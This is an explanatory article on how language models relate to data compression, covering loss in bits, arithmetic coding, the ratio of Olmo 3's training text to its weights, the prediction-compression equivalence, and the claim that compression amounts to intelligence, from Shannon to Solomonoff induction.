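# Language models as compressors of their training data and of the world

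## What it means to call a language model a compressor

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Compression means rewriting data in fewer bits, as in a zip file or a JPEG image. A program that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, a link that goes back to Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948. People have drawn very different conclusions from this link, and they mean different things when they call a language model a compressor. The Hutter Prize pays for better compression of Wikipedia, on the theory that this is progress towards artificial intelligence, while the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web.

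### Tokens, loss and bits

A computer stores text as bytes of eight bits each, and a plain English letter takes one byte. Most language models work on tokens instead of bytes. A tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual size of that vocabulary as 30,000 to 300,000 entries. A common word is often one token, and a rare one may take several.

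Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each entry in the vocabulary. The result depends on the model's parameters, also called weights: billions of numbers that start out random. In training, the model computes a probability for the token that really does come next in some passage, and an algorithm nudges the weights so that this probability rises. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The quantity they are lowering is the cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token:

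$$L = -\frac{\log_2 q_1 + \log_2 q_2 + \cdots + \log_2 q_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, and $q_1$, $q_2$ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to each token in turn, given all the earlier ones. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. A four-token passage with token probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/1,024 therefore takes 15 bits, a loss of 3.75 bits per token. Because different tokenizers split text into different numbers of tokens, researchers who compare models often divide the total by the number of bytes instead.

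These units are literally bits, because a technique called arithmetic coding can use the model's probabilities to encode the text as a string of zeros and ones of almost exactly that total length. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) puts the overhead at two bits for a whole text.

Training on this objective alone produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoner. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents both stages for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The team trained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, then on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then on a smaller set of long documents. In post-training, the team trained the models to imitate sample answers, then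 used pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward, for instance for solving a mathematics problem correctly. Training the base model took over 90% of the computing.

The match between loss and code length describes what base training optimizes. Reinforcement learning optimizes reward, and nothing in it requires the finished assistant to predict web text as well as its base model did. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measured what post-training adds by looking for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task using the model's weights. Any extra training data or added parameters counted as part of the program. With base models, the best scores on mathematics, translation and instruction following typically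 required programs of megabytes to gigabytes. With post-trained models, far shorter programs did as well, and for some tasks 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. These figures are upper limits, since no method can find the true shortest program. Still, they suggest that base training puts most of the information in place and post-training makes it easy to reach, so tests of a chatbot measure the combined effect of both stages.

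### Three claims that share one word

Compression can be lossless, which allows exact recovery of the original, or lossy, which allows only an approximate reconstruction (*Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, 2026). A zip file is lossless and a JPEG is lossy. Language models are described as both kinds of compressor, and accounts differ on what they compress.

The most modest claim is that a language model joined to a coder can losslessly encode any text. The sender runs the model over the text, and the coder turns the model's probabilities into bits. The receiver runs the same model, uses the bits to recover the first token, feeds that token back in to get the next set of probabilities, and continues until the text is complete. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) adds the condition that the encoder and decoder must both have the model. The weights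 act as a shared codebook for the bits that carry the message.

A language model can be used to encode any text losslessly, including text that is false, new or nonsensical, so long as the model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. It can also encode other kinds of data. In *Language Modeling is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) combined Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, with an arithmetic coder. This reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size and a gigabyte of recorded speech to 23.1%, though Meta had trained the model mainly on text. Random bytes grew slightly, to 103.2%, because random data has no pattern to exploit. Lossless encoding requires almost nothing of the model, so the interesting quantity is the length of the code.

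The most direct way to show that a language model can compress a file is to encode the file, decode it, and check that every byte matches. Researchers often skip that step and convert the loss into a file size, a shortcut that *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) describes for sound recordings. The conversion gives a valid estimate of length, but it does not test whether the decoder can reproduce the encoder's probabilities exactly, and without that the file is unreadable. The size also depends on whether the weights are counted. Llama 2 7B takes up about 14 gigabytes, so when Delétang and colleagues added the weights to the compressed Wikipedia file, the total came to 1,408.9% of the original. Gzip, an ordinary compression program only a few kilobytes in size, reduced the same file to 32.3% of the original. The model would have to compress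 roughly 60 gigabytes of similar text before its output and weights together took up less space than gzip's output.

gzip also shows how little this claim implies about knowledge. It has no training corpus and no weights, and it is a lossless compressor all the same. With a language model, almost all of the gain comes from better predictions, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes, but a short code does not reveal what makes the predictions good. *Physics-Aware, Shannon-Optimal Compression via Arithmetic Coding for Distributional Fidelity* (2026) starts from the same premise in another field: the coder only carries out a given probability model, and any physical structure has to enter through the probabilities.

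A stronger claim, and the one behind the JPEG comparison, is that the weights are a lossy summary of the training text. No file of bits accompanies the weights in this case, so whatever survives of the corpus is in the weights themselves, and someone has to get it out by prompting. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) defends a version of this claim and explicitly separates it from the use of models as lossless compressors. Its everyday examples are MP3, which drops frequencies that people typically cannot hear, and JPEG, which drops colour variations that people hardly see. People decided what these formats would drop. For language models, Conklin and colleagues propose that training keeps the information that helps to predict the text that follows and discards the rest.

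Getting a model to reproduce a passage is not enough to show that its weights contain a summary of that passage. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. With enough effort, a user can make a model output almost any string, and a model may also work out a string rather than recall it. For example, if a training document states the value of 2 to the power of 100, a model that can multiply can produce that value without having stored it. The paper therefore compares code lengths. It counts the bits needed to encode a passage with the help of a reference model that captures the general patterns of such text, then counts again with the model under study added. The reduction in bits, which the paper calls unintended memorization, measures what the model retains about that passage beyond what general competence supplies.

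The strongest claim is that the weights summarize the world the text describes. Morris and colleagues use "generalization" for something similar, the information a model holds about the process that generated its data. But the process that generates web text is people writing, and people copy errors, tell stories and argue for things they do not believe. A model could capture that process well and still be a poor guide to the world. If nearly every web page gave the wrong birth year for a minor composer, a faithful summary of the text would contain the wrong year. But if a model gave the right year by inferring it from the dates of the composer's schooling and first concert, that would be evidence of something beyond a summary of the text.

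Evidence for the claim that a language model compresses the world has to come from cases of that kind, from questions whose answers the corpus implies but never states, or from inside the model. For evidence from inside the model, researchers would need to find quantities that track the state of what the text is about and show that the model's outputs depend on them. A correct answer alone is weak evidence, since it may have been in the training text, and ruling that out requires knowing what the training text was.

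### How much text, how many weights

For most models, nobody outside the developer knows what text was used for training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) points out that even the strongest openly released models usually come with their weights but not their data. Olmo 3 is an exception. Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* is a public download of the cleaned web pages and academic papers, with links to the remaining sources, and Ai2 has separately released the mix of documents it used for training. Readers can therefore compare the size of the text with the size of the weights.

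The cleaned web pages contain 36.5 trillion bytes and 8.14 trillion tokens, or about 4.5 bytes per token. Minixhofer and colleagues report 173 billion bytes and 39.3 billion tokens for a sample of the same training mix, or 4.4 bytes per token. The lower figure is safer to use here. Ettinger and colleagues trained the models in a number format that takes two bytes per parameter. The smaller model, called 7B, has about 7.3 billion parameters.

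| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in pretraining | 5.93 trillion | 5.5 trillion |
| Text, at 4.4 bytes per token | about 26 terabytes | about 24 terabytes |
| Weights, at 2 bytes per parameter | about 14.7 gigabytes | about 64 gigabytes |
| Text to weights | about 1,800 to 1 | about 380 to 1 |

The later stages of base training would add less than 4% to the text. Repetition is a bigger correction, because the team deliberately included some documents more than once. They tried to keep any category of text from repeating more than about four to seven times. If every document had appeared seven times, which is far more repetition than the mix contains, the distinct text would total 3.7 terabytes and the ratio for the smaller model would be about 250 to 1. Other models may have higher ratios. The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.0, also fully documented, trained on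 15 trillion tokens, more than twice as many per parameter as Olmo 3 7B.

A ratio of 1,800 to 1 does not by itself show that anything was lost, since a short program can reproduce a multiplication table of any size exactly. The Wikipedia result gives a rough idea of how far the training text could shrink without loss. At 8.9% of their original size, the 26 terabytes would take up about 2.3 terabytes, some 160 times the size of the smaller model's weights. The rest of the web may compress differently from Wikipedia, and a better predictor might improve on that one model's 8.9%. But the compressed text would have to be another 160 times smaller for weights of this size to hold the whole corpus exactly, or more than 20 times smaller on the extreme assumption about repetition. It therefore seems safe to conclude that the weights alone cannot restore the training text.

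If someone used a 7B model such as Olmo 3 to encode its own training corpus losslessly, the weights would add well under 1% to the 2.3-terabyte encoded file, so the model would be an excellent compressor even with its weights counted. Olmo 3 can encode its corpus without losing a byte even though its weights have lost most of that corpus, because the encoded file contains the missing detail.

We cannot tell from the ratio which information survived, or whether the losses explain anything a user would notice. A chatbot might invent a reference because the real one did not fit in its weights. But if a model with room to spare also invents references, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in how its developers rewarded its answers. Similarly, good reasoning might result from compression or merely occur alongside it. The question throughout is which facts about language models' behaviour follow from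 their being compressors in one of these three senses.

Proofs establish what must happen under stated assumptions, which real models may not meet. Controlled training experiments let researchers choose every fact in the data and observe the result, but they usually use small models. Measurements inside a model can find information that the model never uses. Observations of released models capture behaviour at full scale but rarely isolate its cause.

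## Why predicting text and compressing it are the same task

A language model's loss and a compressed file's length are measured in the same unit because any code can be converted into a set of probabilities, and vice versa. Shannon proved the central result in 1948. Arithmetic coding, which Richard Pasco and Jorma Rissanen each described in 1976, made it practical to apply this result to long texts.

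### Code lengths as probabilities

A code gives every possible text its own string of bits, its codeword. When several codewords follow one another in a file, the reader has to know where each one ends, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. If 01 is a codeword, then 010 and 0111 cannot be codewords too. This makes short codewords expensive. Half of all endless strings of bits begin with 0, a quarter begin with 01, and a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ begin with any particular codeword of length $\ell$. Since no string can begin with two different codewords, these fractions add up to at most 1:

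$$\sum_x 2^{-\ell(x)} \le 1$$

Probabilities also add up to 1. A text with an $\ell$-bit codeword therefore has an implied probability of $2^{-\ell}$, and a text with probability $p$ should have a codeword of $-\log_2 p$ bits. Suppose a source produces four possible texts with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have exactly the right lengths, and they average 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits for a code that uses codewords of equal length.

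Shannon's source coding theorem states that no code can do better than this on average. If a source $D$ produces text $x$ with probability $D(x)$, the average codeword has at least as many bits as the entropy of the source:

$$H(D) = -\sum_x D(x)\log_2 D(x)$$

Building a working compressor for English from this theorem is difficult for two reasons. Nobody knows the true probability of an English text, and there are far too many texts to list with their codewords. A language model helps with the first difficulty by estimating a text's probability as the product of its token probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so $-\log_2$ of the estimated probability is the total of the token losses.

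### Arithmetic coding

Arithmetic coding computes the codeword for one text without having to list the others. If the model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the text has probability 1/64 and its ideal codeword length is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits.

The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all the tokens in the vocabulary, in a fixed order, giving each a width equal to its probability. Suppose the text's first token has probability 1/2 and the tokens before it in the order have a total probability of 1/2. The first token's share is then the upper half. The encoder keeps that half and divides it in the same way, using the model's probabilities for the second position. If the second token has probability 1/4 and the tokens before it in the order total 1/4, its share runs from 5/8 to 6/8. If the third token has probability 1/8 and the tokens before it in the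 order total 5/8, the last interval runs from 45/64 to 46/64.

| Token | Probability | Interval | Width | Bits so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Second | 1/4 | 5/8 to 6/8 | 1/8 | 101 |
| Third | 1/8 | 45/64 to 46/64 | 1/64 | 101101 |

In binary, 45/64 is 0.101101, and every number that begins with those six digits lies in the last interval, so the compressed text is 101101. To decode it, the receiver runs the same model and makes the same first division. 45/64 falls in the upper half, which identifies the first token. The receiver feeds that token to the model, divides the upper half according to the new probabilities, identifies the second token by which part contains 45/64, and continues. An end-of-text token or a stored length marks where to stop.

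The width of the last interval always equals the probability of the text, but intervals seldom line up with binary fractions as neatly as they do here. Delétang and colleagues work through the four-letter string AIXI, for which a toy model gives an interval from 0.322 to 0.341. The ideal length is about 5.7 bits and the actual codeword has 7, far fewer than the 32 bits of the original four bytes. In general, one can take the midpoint of the interval and keep its first $\lceil -\log_2 p \rceil + 1$ binary digits, where $p$ is the probability of the text and the brackets mean rounding up. Dropping the remaining digits lowers the number by at most half the interval's width, so the shortened number and every number that begins with the same digits stay inside the interval. The resulting codeword is always less than 2 bits longer than the ideal.

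Those 2 bits are for the whole document. Huffman coding, an older method, gives each token a whole number of bits when it encodes tokens separately, so even a token with probability 0.99 takes 1 bit instead of the ideal 0.0145. A thousand such tokens in a row take 1,000 bits this way, but fewer than 17 with arithmetic coding. The saving matters for language models because they often give the right token a probability close to 1.

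In practice, coders work with whole numbers. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression*, divide each distribution into $2^{24}$ equal shares and give every token at least one, so that any text can be encoded.

If $M$ is the model and documents come from a source $D$, the average length of the file satisfies

$$\text{average bits} \le H(D, M) + 2, \qquad H(D,M) = H(D) + \mathrm{KL}(D \,\|\, M)$$

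Here $H(D, M)$ is the cross-entropy, the quantity that pretraining lowers, counted per document instead of per token. It is the sum of the entropy of the source, which no model can reduce, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra bits caused by the mismatch between the model and the source. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time has an entropy of 0.971 bits per toss. A model that assigns heads a probability of 50% uses 1 bit per toss, so the divergence is 0.029 bits.

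Nobody knows the entropy of human text, so a loss figure alone cannot show how much a model could still improve. Comparing two models on text from the same source is easier, because the entropy is the same for both and any difference in average compressed length comes from the mismatch between model and text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* makes this comparison using a 7-billion-parameter model and small sets of extra weights, called adapters, trained on ten topics from a collection of chatbot conversations. On a size measure that counts tokens instead of bytes, the base model reduced new conversations to 0.18 of their original size. Adapters for the wrong topics reduced them to 0.13 on average, and the adapter for the right topic reduced them to 0.09, so half of the base model's compressed size was due to mismatch.

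### From a compressor back to a predictor

The reverse direction, from compression to prediction, is harder. Assigning each text $x$ the probability $2^{-\ell(x)}$ makes its loss equal to its code length, but a language model has to supply the probability of the next token given only the start of a text. Computing this from the code lengths of whole texts requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 entries, there are $50{,}000^{100}$ continuations of 100 tokens, too many for any computer to add up.

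Mazor, Morgan and Pass, in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (October 2026), showed that the calculation is feasible when the compressor is monotone, or order-preserving, meaning that its codewords come in the same dictionary order as the texts they stand for. Arithmetic coding has this property because it lays out texts along the line in order. The theorem covers programs whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the text. One can turn a predictor whose loss is within $\delta$ bits of the best possible into an order-preserving compressor whose average length is within $\delta + 2$ bits of the best possible. One can also turn an order-preserving compressor within $\delta$ bits of the best possible into a predictor within $\delta$ bits.

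The first half of the proof is arithmetic coding. The second half starts by decoding random bits. We toss a coin for each bit, stop as soon as the bits form a codeword, and output the text it stands for. Under this procedure, a text with a 10-bit codeword has a probability of at least 1/1,024, so its loss is at most 10 bits. The procedure generates texts with suitable probabilities, but it does not yet calculate those probabilities.

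A decoder that preserves dictionary order solves that problem. All texts that begin with "The cat" are adjacent in the dictionary, so the random strings that decode to them form one unbroken run. A program can find each end of the run by binary search, repeatedly decoding the string in the middle of the remaining range and discarding the half that can't contain the end. For strings of 1,000 bits, this takes about 1,000 steps instead of $2^{1000}$. The number of strings in the run, divided by the number of all strings, is the probability that a text begins with "The cat". The program can find the probability of "The cat sat" the same way and divide it by the probability of "The cat" to get the probability of "sat" after "The cat".

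Without the order-preserving property, the equivalence can fail badly. The counterexample depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would settle the P versus NP problem, but modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do. If they do, then so does a pseudorandom generator, a program $g$ that stretches a random seed of $n$ bits into $2n$ bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits.

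Suppose each document consists of $g(x)$ followed by $x$, where $g$ is a pseudorandom generator that stretches a random $n$-bit seed $x$ to $2n$ bits. A compressor can keep only the seed, because the decoder can recompute $g(x)$. With a 1,000-bit seed, this shrinks 3,000 bits to 1,000, which is exactly the entropy. A predictor reads from left to right, so it must predict $g(x)$ before it sees $x$. For large $n$, every efficient predictor has a loss close to $2n$ bits or higher, at least about twice what the compressor needs. Prediction would be easy if the seed came first, so the order of the information causes the failure. Mazor, Morgan and Pass also proved that if one-way functions of a slightly weaker kind do not exist, any efficient compressor yields an approximately equally good predictor. Whether "prediction is compression" holds for all efficient compressors therefore depends on an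 open question in cryptography.

The counterexample shows that the slogan needs a condition, but it does not show that ordinary text has this problem, because no one writes web pages by stretching random seeds. Delétang and colleagues' earlier attempt at the reverse conversion also illustrates how errors can build up. They turned gzip into a text generator by adding each possible next byte to a passage and measuring how much the compressed file grew. A byte that added $k$ bits got a weight of $2^{-k}$. Given part of a Wikipedia article on the House of Lords, gzip produced jumbled letters, while Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, produced fluent sentences.

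One reason is that code lengths are whole numbers, so the ratio between two such weights is always a power of two. If the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the closest this method can get is 2/3 and 1/3. It then loses 0.014 bits at every token, and the losses add up over the text, whereas a conversion that works from whole texts has its error only once. gzip is also a much weaker compressor than a large language model. It needs about 2.6 bits per byte of Wikipedia, while the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla needs 0.66, so even a perfect conversion would guarantee only a poor language model.

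### Counting the model itself

The bound on file length leaves out the model, which the receiver also needs. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice trains a network to compress some data for Bob. She must send him the compressed bits and either the network's weights or a recipe for training an identical network.

Sending the weights gives a two-part code, whose total is the description length:

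$$\text{description length} = \text{bits for the model} + \text{bits for the data, given the model}$$

The minimum description length principle, which Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to prefer the model that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and to encode the data with it. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) describes it as learning by compression without overfitting, that is, without fitting accidents of the data. Suppose it takes 10 bits to state that a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Over a million tosses, this information saves about 29,000 bits compared with assuming a fair coin. Over 100 tosses it saves only about 3 bits, so the simpler fair-coin model gives the smaller total.

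A prequential code sends the training program instead of the trained weights. Alice and Bob start with the same program and the same random weights. Alice encodes the first passage with the untrained network, and Bob decodes it. Both then train their networks on that passage before moving to the next, and repeat this until the end. The total code length is the size of the training program plus the network's loss on each passage just before training on it. The weights add nothing to this total, even if there are billions of them, because Bob's computer reconstructs them. Early passages take more bits because the network predicts them poorly. A network that gives equal probability to all 32,000 entries in its vocabulary needs about 15 bits per token.

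Delétang and colleagues note that training a network while it compresses the data tends to give a smaller total size when the network has very many parameters. However, the compressor and decompressor must both carry out the whole training run. A compressor of this kind, built by the programmer Fabrice Bellard, led a public ranking of programs that compress Wikipedia in 2024.

Researchers who compare language models often leave out the model's size when measuring compression. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), which reports a correlation between compression and benchmark scores, does this too, though it acknowledges that strictly the parameters should count. The omission matters for an archive that holds a single file, because the decoder counts toward the total size, but it matters less for people who already share a model and can spread its size over everything they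 exchange.

### Text models on images and sound

The conclusion of the best-known experiment in the field also depends on whether the weights count toward the compressed size. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2 and other models to compress Wikipedia, recorded speech and a gigabyte of small greyscale image patches. The models accepted only text, so the team mapped each byte of image or sound to one of 128 characters and stored the lost bit separately. Each model processed 2,048 bytes at a time, without access to earlier pieces, while the figures below for gzip, PNG (a standard lossless format for images) and FLAC (one for sound) come from whole files.

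| Compressed size, as a share of the original | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Speech, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| PNG | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| FLAC | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 228.9% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,021.0% |

Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, even though it was trained on text. The paper's abstract gives still lower figures, 43.4% of the original size for images and 16.4% for speech. Since the weights stayed fixed, the model had to learn each piece's patterns from the bytes it had already seen, which researchers call in-context learning, and it compressed better as it went along. As with Llama 2, the gain disappears when the weights are counted, because the compressed gigabyte of speech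 then takes up 140 times its original size.

The small network, with 3.2 million parameters, had the opposite problem. Counting its weights barely changed its compression rate, and it comfortably beat gzip on Wikipedia. But it more than doubled the size of the image data, using about 17 bits per byte where a model with no information would need 8. The network had learned to assign high probability to English text, and logarithmic loss heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions.

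Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues trained small networks, of 0.8 to 40.3 megabytes, on 165 gigabytes of text, images, sound or mixtures of these, and tested them on a gigabyte of each kind of data from other sources. With the weights included in the compressed size, their best networks beat standard compressors whenever the training data included the kind of data in the test. On sound, the compressed size was 49% of the original, against 54% for FLAC and 51% for Bellard's program. Networks trained on a mixture of all three kinds did almost as well on each as networks trained on that kind alone, so a small network can be a general compressor for the kinds of data it was trained on. The networks did not beat the standard compressors on kinds of data missing from their training. At this size, there was no sign of the transfer from text to other data that Chinchilla had shown, and Chinchilla's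 advantage disappears when its weights are counted.

### What it takes to decode a file

The sender and receiver must compute identical probabilities, which is a serious obstacle in practice because one wrongly decoded token spoils every later prediction. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* reports a test in which two Apple laptops with different chips ran the same Llama 3.1 model. One laptop encoded 150 short files, and the other decoded none of them correctly.

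The cause is rounding. In the 16-bit arithmetic that language models often use, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, and different hardware adds in different orders. One remedy is for both machines to round their probabilities to the same coarse grid, using extra bits to settle cases near a boundary. When the tolerance was large enough for the two laptops, every file decoded correctly, but the compressed size of a 10-megabyte Wikipedia sample rose from 7.8% to 24.9% of the original. Yan and colleagues rewrote the underlying routines so that sender and receiver always add in the same order on the same kind of hardware, which requires no extra bits.

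Speed is the other obstacle. Adams, Neubauer and colleagues (2026), in *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes*, used a model with half a billion parameters to compress text about 7 to 1, not counting the size of the model's weights. Their fastest setup, on an Nvidia A100 data-centre chip, handled 181 kilobytes per second, or a gigabyte in about an hour and a half. Much of their gain came from noticing that an arithmetic encoder needs only the interval of the token that occurs, not the probabilities of the whole vocabulary.

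Decoding is harder to speed up than encoding. The encoder has the whole text and can process many positions at once, but the decoder cannot divide the interval for a token until it has recovered all the tokens before it. Yan and colleagues tested having the model predict several tokens at once. Suppose a passage is equally likely to continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles". A model that is given the first word before it predicts the second needs 1 bit for the pair. If it must predict both words at once, it gives each first word and each second word a probability of 1/2, and the pair takes 2 bits. In their tests, predicting six tokens at a time made the output two to three times larger. Their best token-by-token results were 2.4 to 2.7 times smaller than those of xz, a strong conventional compressor, but took far longer to produce. They also cite an economic analysis in which, at current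 prices, the savings in storage take years to repay the cost of the computing.

### What the equivalence leaves open

A coder receives only probabilities from a model, so two models that give the same probabilities produce identical files, whatever happens inside them. The compressors above include networks that never change their weights and a network that learns as it compresses. *Diffuse to Compress* (2026) adds diffusion language models, which do not have to generate text strictly from left to right. The equivalence holds for all of them, so we cannot use it to determine which kind of computation a given model performs.

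The equivalence is between a model's total loss and the total length of the compressed file, and a single fact barely affects either. If a model gives a rare birth year a probability of 1/1,024 instead of 1/2, the file grows by 9 bits, which is negligible for a corpus of trillions of tokens. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ in the facts they get right. A model that compresses text well may also write poorly. The loss measures the probability the model assigns to text that people have already written. When the model generates its own text, small errors can accumulate until the output no longer resembles human writing, as Delétang and colleagues point out.

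Two predictors could each give a probability of 0.99 to every correct digit in a document that lists the first 1,000 digits of π, one by storing the digits in a table and the other by calculating them. Both would compress the list to about 15 bits. From the 1,001st digit on, the predictor with the table could only guess, which takes 3.3 bits per digit, while the other would predict as well as before. Including the model's size in the compressed size would also distinguish them if the list were long enough, because the table has to grow with the list and the program that calculates the digits does not. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, is based on the same contrast. Pretraining, however, lowers only the loss on the text, which is the same for both predictors on the first 1,000 digits.

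## The argument that compression amounts to intelligence

People who equate compression with intelligence generalize from cases like the digits of π, where the shorter of two programs is also the one that seems to understand the digits. They argue that a program can shorten a text only by exploiting its regularities, and that those in human writing come from grammar, facts and reasoning. A program that exploited all of them would therefore have to know much of what the writers knew. Some steps of this argument are theorems about ideal machines that nobody can build, and others are conjectures about real machines.

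### People as text predictors

Shannon measured how well people predict English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). A volunteer guessed a passage one symbol at a time, choosing from the 26 letters and the space, and kept guessing each symbol until they got it right. In one passage of 102 symbols, the first guess was right for 79, and only eight took more than five guesses. The symbols that were hard to guess tended to come at the start of a word.

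Shannon then imagined that the volunteer had an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order. The twin could reconstruct the passage from only the number of guesses the volunteer needed for each symbol. The numbers are therefore a lossless code, with a human brain as the shared model, and they can be stored in few bits because most of them are 1. From tests with up to 100 letters of context, Shannon estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

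The computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed holding machines to the same standard. Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that completing "Roses are ___" takes the same knowledge of the world as answering the question "What are roses?" Conditional probability makes the link exact. A program that knew the true probability of every stretch of human dialogue could compute

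$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \frac{P(\text{question followed by answer})}{P(\text{question})}$$

and give each answer as often as people give it. A judge exchanging typed messages with the program could not tell it from a person, so it would pass the test of machine intelligence that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, draws this conclusion for ideal text compression, "if it were possible".

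The conclusion holds only for a perfect predictor. A program whose files are 10% longer than the ideal might lack every ability needed to remove that last 10%. Shannon's figures seemed to offer a more practical target, since a program that needed at most 1.3 bits per character would match human guessers. In 2007 Baldrson reported in the Slashdot post *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold* that a program by Alexander Rhatushnyak had reached 1.319 bits per character on 100 million bytes of Wikipedia. In 2009 Rhatushnyak got below 1.28 bits with a program that could not hold a conversation.

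The two figures describe different kinds of text. Shannon's volunteers guessed letters from a book, without capitals or punctuation, while the Wikipedia file contains links, tables and formatting code, which have their own regularities. Mahoney's estimate of the training text needed, given in *Ph.D. Dissertation Status* as 100 million to 10 billion characters, also turned out far too low. Olmo 3 7B trained on about 26 trillion bytes, 2,600 times the upper figure.

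Still, Mahoney was right about the direction, since programs that started out as text predictors now pass versions of Turing's test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a human character, judges in five-minute conversations mistook it for the real person 73% of the time. But GPT-4.5 had also been through post-training, so its success cannot be credited to prediction alone.

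### The shortest program

Mahoney's ideal depends on the true probabilities of human text, which nobody knows. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't require them. It is written $K(x)$ and is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a string $x$. Very few strings have a program much shorter than themselves. The Hutter Prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, shows this by counting files. There are so few short files that fewer than 0.4% of files can shrink by even one byte.

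No program can compute $K(x)$ for every string. If one could, a second program, a few thousand bits long, could use it to check strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But the second program would then describe that string in only a few thousand bits, which is a contradiction. Programmers can keep looking for shorter programs that produce a given file, but they have no general way to tell whether they have found the shortest.

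The usual reply is that two people can compare how far each has shortened the same file without knowing how short it could get. Compression can therefore still be used for ranking, but this leaves open how much of the remaining distance to the minimum matters.

$K(x)$ also depends on the programming language, which the theory calls the reference language. If an interpreter for language A can be written in 100 kilobytes of language B, any program in A can run in B with the interpreter added, so the shortest program in B is at most 100 kilobytes longer than the shortest in A. That difference hardly matters for a gigabyte of Wikipedia, but it is much larger than a single sentence, so the theory can't be used to decide which of two sentences is simpler. Someone could also design a language in which a one-bit program prints the Wikipedia file. Defenders reply that nobody would choose such a language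 in good faith, which is fair, but the theory provides no way to judge good faith.

Ray Solomonoff turned program length into a method of prediction in 1964. Take every program whose output begins with the data seen so far, $x$, and give a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U(p)$ is the output of program $p$ on a fixed machine. The probability that the next bit is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$. Short programs get most of the weight, which is a precise form of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well.

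Solomonoff's convergence theorem, from 1978, promises that this method learns any source whose probabilities a program can compute. Call the source $\mu$ and its complexity $K(\mu)$. The weighted sum includes $\mu$ with a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so $M(x)$ is never less than about $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$. Taking logarithms, a code built from $M$ is at most about $K(\mu)$ bits longer than a code built from the true source, however long the data. The prediction errors obey a similar limit, up to a constant:

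$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[(M_t - \mu_t)^2\right] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

$M_t$ and $\mu_t$ are the predicted and true probabilities that bit $t$ is 1, given the earlier bits. If the source takes 10,000 bits to describe, the squared errors $(M_t - \mu_t)^2$ add up to at most about 3,470 on average, even over an endless sequence. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to that sum, so the method can be off by 0.1 or more at most about 347,000 times on average.

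Nobody can run this method, because $M$, like $K$, cannot be computed. The guarantee is also empty when describing the source takes more bits than the data contains. That may well be true of human writing, whose source includes the people who write and the world they write about. The theorem also covers only predictions about further data from the same source.

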